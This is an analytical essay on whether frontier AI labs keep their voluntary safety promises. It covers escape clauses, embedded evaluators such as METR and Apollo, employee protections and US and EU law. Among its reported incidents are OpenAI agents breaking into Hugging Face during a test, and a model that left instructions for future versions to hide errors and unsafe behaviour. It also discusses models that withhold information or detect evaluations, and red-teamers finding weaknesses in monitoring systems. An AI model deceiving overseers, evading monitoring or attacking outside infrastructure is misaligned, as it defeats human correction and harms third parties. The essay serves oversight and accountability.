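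eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the report's framework didn't suit how it develops AI. Mistral releases model weights for anyone to download, so its customers can add the safety controls they need. It told Axios that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a danger, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them. This is a fair objection to judging an open model by the controls a lab runs on its own servers, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. A company can write one whether or not it publishes its weights.

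The grades are only a rough guide. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their results. It relied mostly on what companies disclosed and couldn't check their claims independently, so it had to assume that official reports were true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

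The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because it doesn't depend on averages or weights. Anyone can check it by comparing two versions of a policy to see whether a promise was removed. People who think it would be a mistake for one lab to pause alone can accept the finding and still disagree with the reviewers about whether the change was bad.

### When is a promise with an exception better?

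Some of the rules Anthropic dropped were poor. In 2023 it had planned to require stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and act alone. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards. It also found that frequent full assessments had led its staff to run tests often rather than well. A lab that could never correct such mistakes would waste effort on the wrong dangers.

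Central banks have the same difficulty in wars and financial crises. The economists Robert Flood and Peter Isard argued in 1989 that a central bank could do better by following a simple rule in normal times and departing from it after an unusually large shock. Susanne Lohmann developed the idea in 1992 with a model in which a government hands monetary policy to an independent central banker. The government can overrule the banker but suffers a loss if it does, which deters it from interfering over small matters. In a severe crisis the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the power to overrule affects policy without being used.

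An exception of this kind is an escape clause, and how much a lab must pay to use it matters a great deal. Suppose Larkfield has promised to pause whenever its safeguards aren't ready, and they aren't ready for ten releases. On nine, releasing early would gain Larkfield 20 but leave society as a whole 30 worse off. On the tenth, a reckless rival is about to take the lead. Assume that Anthropic's argument is right in that case, so that pausing would leave society 100 worse off, and that Larkfield would gain 80 by going ahead. To use the escape clause, Larkfield must pay a fee to charity, which hurts Larkfield but isn't a loss to society.

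| Larkfield's promise | What it does | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | Releases early all ten times | 270 |
| Always pause, no exceptions | Pauses all ten times | 100 |
| Pause, or pay 10 | Pays and releases early all ten times | 270 |
| Pause, or pay 50 | Pauses nine times, pays once | 0 |
| Pause, or pay 90 | Pauses all ten times | 100 |

A rigid promise is better than none, and a promise with an exception that Larkfield can use for a fee between 20 and 80 is better still. If the fee is lower, Larkfield will use the exception whenever it is convenient, and a fee near zero makes the promise no better than having none. If the fee is higher, Larkfield will never use the exception.

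The method also fails if a lab gains as much from releasing early on an ordinary occasion as it does in an emergency. If Larkfield could make 90 from an ordinary early release, any fee high enough to prevent that release would also prevent one in an emergency. This is a serious problem for AI labs because a close race both strengthens the case for an exception and increases the profit from abusing one.

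Even a good exception makes a promise less reassuring before anyone uses it. If a central bank can depart from its rule, people expect slightly higher inflation all the time because they allow for the chance that it will. A regulator likewise has to allow for the chance that Larkfield won't pause.

### Four tests for an exception

The theory suggests four questions to ask about any lab's escape clause.

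- Can outsiders see whether the conditions for using it have been met? If they can't, they can't tell an emergency from an excuse.
- Does using it cost the lab enough to stop it doing so for convenience?
- Does somebody who wouldn't profit from the exception have to confirm it?
- Does the original rule come back afterwards?

The last question matters because an exception that never ends amounts to repealing the rule. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed at the old rate in 1821. Economists have since described the gold standard as a rule with an escape clause, because people who expected a return to the old rate had less reason to lose faith in the currency during the war.

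Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses are specific enough to test.

| Test | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conditions | Weak. The promise to delay lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Better. A rival's release is public, though its safeguards may not be |
| Costly to use | Somewhat. Anthropic may have to publish an unflattering account of the risks | Slightly. OpenAI has to announce the change |
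| Confirmed by someone else | Partly. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may have to approve | No. OpenAI judges for itself |
| Rule returns afterwards | On paper, if the conditions for delay are met again | Nothing requires it |

Anthropic admitted that it often wouldn't know enough about its competitors to be sure which situation it was in. A rival's unreleased model could end its lead, and outsiders couldn't verify this. OpenAI's clause is easier to check because it applies only if the rival has released something.

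Anthropic's clause is harder to invoke and has a stronger check on its use. If Anthropic decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high, but goes ahead partly because rivals are just as dangerous, it has to explain in its risk report how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to persuade governments to act. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The trustees' approval is a meaningful check because they have no financial interest in the company, although they aren't outsiders as a regulator would be. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises on these decisions, and the company's leaders can override it.

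Anthropic's trust has to approve the use of this argument, but the company's board can rewrite the whole policy after only consulting the trust. Changing the rule could therefore be easier than using the exception. The trust could respond by replacing directors, but that takes longer than publishing a new version of the policy.

The changes at Google DeepMind and Meta fare worse, if the reviewers described them correctly. Both companies weakened a promise instead of adding a defined exception to it, so they faced no set consequence and have no duty to restore it. Anthropic's change to its original promise in February 2026 looks similar. Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if its rivals didn't make similar ones, but it replaced the rule permanently, and did so before the danger it feared had arrived.

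Larkfield could write a clause that did well on all four tests. It might promise to release a model with unfinished safeguards only after a named outside evaluator had confirmed that a rival was already selling an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Larkfield would give away its profits from the model until the safeguards were ready, and the exception would expire after ninety days unless the evaluator renewed it. Larkfield could keep its place at the frontier but would have little reason to invent an emergency. It would also need to promise, say, a year's notice before changing the clause, or it could escape the arrangement by publishing a new version.

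Clauses that depend on competitors also affect where a regulator should focus. If several labs' promises all lapse when one rival is careless, a single bad release could end them all at once, just when the regulator most needs them. Forcing the careless lab to improve its safeguards might keep the other labs' promises in force, so one well-chosen intervention could make several others unnecessary.

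## Can outsiders check whether a lab keeps its promises?

Suppose a regulator thinks a lab called Larkfield is as likely to be careful as careless. After each release, Larkfield reports that it ran all the tests it promised. If no outsider can verify these reports, a careless lab would send the same ones, so even ten of them should not change the regulator's estimate. Officials may still come to trust Larkfield without good reason, because people get used to good news.

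Now suppose an outside team inspects Larkfield after each release. The team never accuses a careful lab, and it catches a careless one 60% of the time. One clean inspection should raise the regulator's confidence that Larkfield is careful from 50% to 71%, and three should raise it to 94%. If the team would catch a careless lab only 10% of the time, three clean inspections should raise it only to 58%. Better inspections also make a lab more likely to keep its promise, because it has less to gain by cheating if it expects outsiders to catch it. But these figures assume each inspection is a new, independent chance to find the problem. If Larkfield keeps the same records off limits every time, the second and third inspections add very little.

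### Why isn't it enough to test the finished model?

Outside researchers have mostly tested models shortly before release. They can learn something about the model this way, but not whether the lab guarded the weights during training, skipped tests on an earlier version, or let its own staff use the model for months without safeguards. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's work, includes a January 2025 argument that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public sees it.

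In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports OpenAI's finding that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the ChatGPT setup that customers use. This is reassuring for customers, but someone who tested only the product would have seen the behaviour less than a hundredth as often.

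Training can also reveal problems that a finished model doesn't. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who received only the final model might never have found those instructions.

Tests also become less informative if models can recognise them. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, measured how often models withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. After special training, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to tell when they were being tested might have affected the results. This is less of a problem with records of a model's everyday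 work inside the lab, but outsiders can read those only with the lab's permission.

### How evaluators got inside

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR corrected the impression that it audited the leading labs, explaining that it had only tried out informal procedures with them and had no formal arrangements for access. By October 2025 it had much more access. To review one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2025) used unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a trial risk assessment, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

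The pledges of 12 September 2026 went further. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised those at OpenAI "employee-like access". Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed their editorial independence.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own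 conclusions. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

The fear of leaks is at least partly justified, because every organisation that holds a lab's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

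### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic also set out for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
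| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

METR's six-person team has company computers, desks and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic will generally try to share even the architecture when the question is important enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In return, the team can't discuss its work with the rest of METR, including colleagues on other projects with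 Anthropic.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and some details of architecture among them. METR can say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

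That last right matters because a reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether it hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR had already partly addressed this in its risk assessment of the four labs by stating that, except where it said otherwise, the labs had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason to mislead them than the labs do.

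### What OpenAI's assessors can do

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Each of the four assessors has a different job:

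- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let it test the monitoring systems again.
- Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment.
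- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't lead models to try, that no model has tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

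| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams can | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
| Whom it can talk to | Employees generally | Employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What the lab can remove from reports | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
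| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether it thought the redaction was justified | How the redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish anything that rests on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose Larkfield had the same rule and an engineer told the assessors that staff had switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the assessors could verify this in the logs, they could report it. If Larkfield hadn't shared the logs and declined to confirm the story, they could say only that it had declined and explain how this limited their conclusions. The rule protects a lab from rumours, but it also gives the lab a great deal of control over what assessors can report about failures that left no written record.

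### Is this employee-like access?

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI programme and thinks the company chose credible assessors, but he argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention the pledge. He thinks this looks like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

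Others gave specific reasons to agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but anyone can check the footnote.

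OpenAI told NPR in a statement that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Neither OpenAI nor Ahmad said that assessors have the same access as an employee, and by any ordinary meaning of Altman's words they don't. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it is too early to know whether it has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it.

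Despite these limits, Apollo may well get everything it needs to test its four claims, which are mostly about how models behave. The limits matter more for promises about how a company behaves. Many broken promises are of this kind, and outsiders tend to discover them by accident, in a conversation or a document. An assessor with Apollo's terms could have spent four months at OpenAI in 2023 without learning that the Superalignment team wasn't getting the chips it was promised.

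### Who pays the checkers?

Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the lab. Its first choice, announced in September, was the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies had also been running a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture does. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run the joint group would still have a reason to hope for a mild report.

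METR is in a better position. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for assessing risks, although labs give it access to their models and free use of them. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can offend a lab without endangering its funding. But it can't do its work without access, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets it. An evaluator that criticises one lab harshly may worry that the next one won't invite it. Bank examiners don't have that worry, because banks must admit them by law.

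Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, since it mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it isn't desperate to please OpenAI.

The White House Accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't say who counts as independent, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the assessors' work, and warns against evaluators judging controls they helped to design. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, which is a reason to be careful about her preferred solution, since it leans towards accredited firms like hers, but the gap she describes is clear.

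### Can six people watch a whole lab?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of experience. John Strand, who owns another security firm, disagreed, calling Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both men work in an industry that sells security testing.

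A small team can find common problems reliably but still miss rare ones. Suppose Larkfield carries out 1,000 training and testing runs in three months, and its evaluators have time to examine 100 of them, chosen at random. If staff broke a safety promise in 50 runs, the evaluators will almost certainly find at least one. The chance falls to about 41% if staff broke it in five runs, and to 10% if they broke it in only one. The evaluators can improve their chances if a monitoring system directs them to suspicious runs, but they will do much worse if Larkfield chooses which 100 they examine.

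Very small outside teams have found weaknesses in labs' monitoring systems. In March 2026 one METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. Finding weaknesses so quickly shows that the checks were worthwhile, but also makes it likely that more remain.

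Evaluators can use AI to read faster, but its output can be unreliable. METR and Redwood sent three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (Mother Jones). If the investigating agents share the flaws of the agents they investigate, both could miss the same things.

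Outside evaluators also have little time. An Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, quotes David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, as saying that the time between generations of models is measured in weeks. An assessment that takes four months could describe models the lab has already replaced. This favours permanent evaluators over visiting ones, and checks on a lab's procedures over checks on any single model.

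### What can employees tell outsiders?

Employees know where the problems are, so a few honest conversations with them can save evaluators months of reading. But employees have to feel safe to talk, and OpenAI put that in doubt on 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge. It confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

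The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about a week later. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job, and gave no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the researchers also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns at the company.

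OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It wouldn't say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

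Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissal is true. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't fairly publish, and a company that lets evaluators in has to be able to punish real leaks. But employees who saw a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR may keep quiet either way, especially if they don't know what he did wrong. A lab could reduce this fear by telling its staff exactly what they may share. Anthropic's rule lets staff treat METR's team as colleagues except on a few named subjects, which makes the limits much clearer than a list of approved people does.

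Employees also have some legal protection. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Because the law requires those companies to follow their own safety frameworks, an employee who tells the attorney general that a company has breached its framework should be protected.

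The protection has large gaps, though. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee in Korbak's position couldn't rely on it for what he told METR. If a lab breaks a promise that isn't in its framework, such as a chief executive's pledge on social media, it may not have broken any law. An employee who reported that would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the public was in specific and substantial danger.

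### Quiet checks and public interventions

Embedded evaluators can change what a lab does without an order, a hearing or press coverage. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The updated review anticipated changes, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. A regulator might have needed months of correspondence to get a similar correction. If this happened often, there could be fewer visible interventions even as labs' conduct improved.

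Having evaluators work all year would replace occasional public intervention with continuous private intervention, which is different from leaving labs alone because they have promised to behave. Six evaluators working all year use six person-years of labour. If a public investigation takes twenty officials three months, it uses five, so the evaluators save labour only if they prevent more than one such investigation a year. They may still be worth having, because they can find a problem before it does harm, and because donors or the lab usually pay for them instead of taxpayers.

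Other labs also learn less from private correction. OSHA's press releases made other workplaces safer because their managers could read them. If METR privately persuades Anthropic to fix a monitoring system, OpenAI may never hear of the problem. Publication restores some of this benefit but can also create demand for public action. According to an NPR article on Boise State Public Radio's site, a recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research had alarmed some people in the field, who were calling for new regulation. Better checking could therefore increase the number of visible interventions in the short run by revealing problems that officials had missed.

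The comparison with bank examiners, which Anthropic makes while admitting it is imperfect, fails when a lab refuses to act on a finding. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change. If METR found that Anthropic was breaking a serious promise and Anthropic wouldn't stop, METR could tell the public, but only someone with legal power could make the company comply.

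## When does a voluntary promise become legally enforceable?

Breaking a promise to the public isn't usually illegal. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, or reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. If Larkfield promised to pause and then didn't, a citizen who sued would probably lose. Officials have better options, such as accusing a lab of deceiving its customers or using one of the new laws that require labs to follow their own safety frameworks.

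### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban, and its 1983 policy statement defines deception. A company's statement, action or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly concern safety are material.

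Suppose Larkfield tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then sells one that no outsider has tested. The FTC would have a good case, because the claim was false. A promise about the future is harder to enforce. If Larkfield sincerely promised in 2024 to pause at a certain threshold and changed its mind in 2026, it was telling the truth in 2024. The FTC's case would be stronger if Larkfield had left the promise on its website after deciding not to keep it.

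The FTC learned to enforce voluntary promises by bringing privacy cases. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook paid no fine, but it accepted an order that barred further misrepresentations and required outside privacy audits for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

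Section 5 generally doesn't let the FTC fine a company for deception until the company has broken an order. But the first case can lead to an order that makes a voluntary promise binding and requires outside inspection, and breaking that order can bring very large fines. Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves, so its enforcement depends on the FTC's willingness to act.

Safety promises may be harder to enforce than privacy promises. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning for applying a new privacy policy to data that customers had handed over under the old one. Nobody gives a lab anything comparable in return for a promise to pause, so the lab can more easily drop the promise. The people most at risk from a biological attack may not be the lab's customers, and the FTC might struggle to show that a pledge made at a summit in Seoul affected anyone's choice of chatbot.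 No court had settled these questions when the FTC opened an investigation of AI labs in 2026.

States have similar consumer-protection laws. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter dated 3 August 2026 that it might have broken such laws when its agents attacked Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance.

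The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack. Bonta's claims are still allegations, but if he won on deception, a lab's public promises could bind it even where no AI law applies.

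### Laws that hold labs to their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.

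A developer can incur a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report a serious incident. The same penalty applies if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

SB 53 also settles some questions that earlier promises left open. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Had SB 53 been in force, Google would probably have broken the law by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google could have argued that the "experimental" release was mainly for evaluating the model, which the law exempts, but that would be hard to argue about a product open to the public.

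The law does much less to stop a lab from rewriting its promises. A lab that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the text doesn't require the justification to be a good one. Larkfield could still drop its promise to pause just before it had to pause, without breaking SB 53.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

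Something similar happened with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version left out the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

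The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but goes further in a few places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The Act also creates an office, funded by large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. This office can write additional reporting rules. A large developer can't legally operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office, although the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

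Illinois kept the audits that the other two states had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work as intended.

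| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Must the lab follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
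| Who can sue for it | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalties and the attorney general's sole authority to enforce them. One state's law can affect the whole industry because a lab is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

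Congress could still override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended replacing them with a federal law that would not require safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. If Congress did this, the labs' frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States, except where deception law applied.

An official can also bind a single lab by agreement. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it needed the California attorney general not to oppose the plan, and he used that leverage. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, says the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Such an agreement can be much more specific than a law, but officials can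 rarely demand one because labs seldom need their permission.

### Europe's offer to labs that sign

The European Union offers AI labs lighter scrutiny if they sign a voluntary code of practice. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it states these duties only in general terms. The code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

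A lab that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and share it with the Commission's AI Office. The lab must decide in advance which risks it considers acceptable, report on each covered model by the time the model goes on sale, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents.

Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether a lab that signed the code is following it, and may take the lab's commitments into account when setting a fine. The AI Office also said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A lab that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

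The maximum penalty behind this offer is larger than any in the American state laws. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. That objection is serious if a supposedly voluntary code adds duties that the legislature never approved. But Meta was free to refuse because the AI Act is binding and the code is not.

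A lab that leaves the code also remains under supervision, unlike the investment banks, which could escape it by leaving the SEC's programme. However, signing is weak evidence that a lab is careful, because a careless one would also like fewer questions. Treating signatories more lightly makes sense only if the AI Office checks that they keep their promises, and its power to fine them is too recent to show how well this works.

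### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had checked which labs met the Seoul deadline, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes these safeguards as measures to stop the model itself from, for example, deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

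OpenAI said it had followed the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model with High hacking ability needed these safeguards before staff used it internally. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

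This defence works only if the framework contained that condition and the model lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Model Republic reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. If a lab explains its rule only when it releases the model in question, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it chose the convenient reading.

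OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also weak. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on its experts' judgment and on substitutes such as a benchmark of computer tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its report, OpenAI described the results of its hacking exercises as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and said that US government testers saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours. Sustained progress on a hacking task doesn't show that a model could secretly sabotage its developer, but it makes the lack of a robust autonomy test harder to justify.

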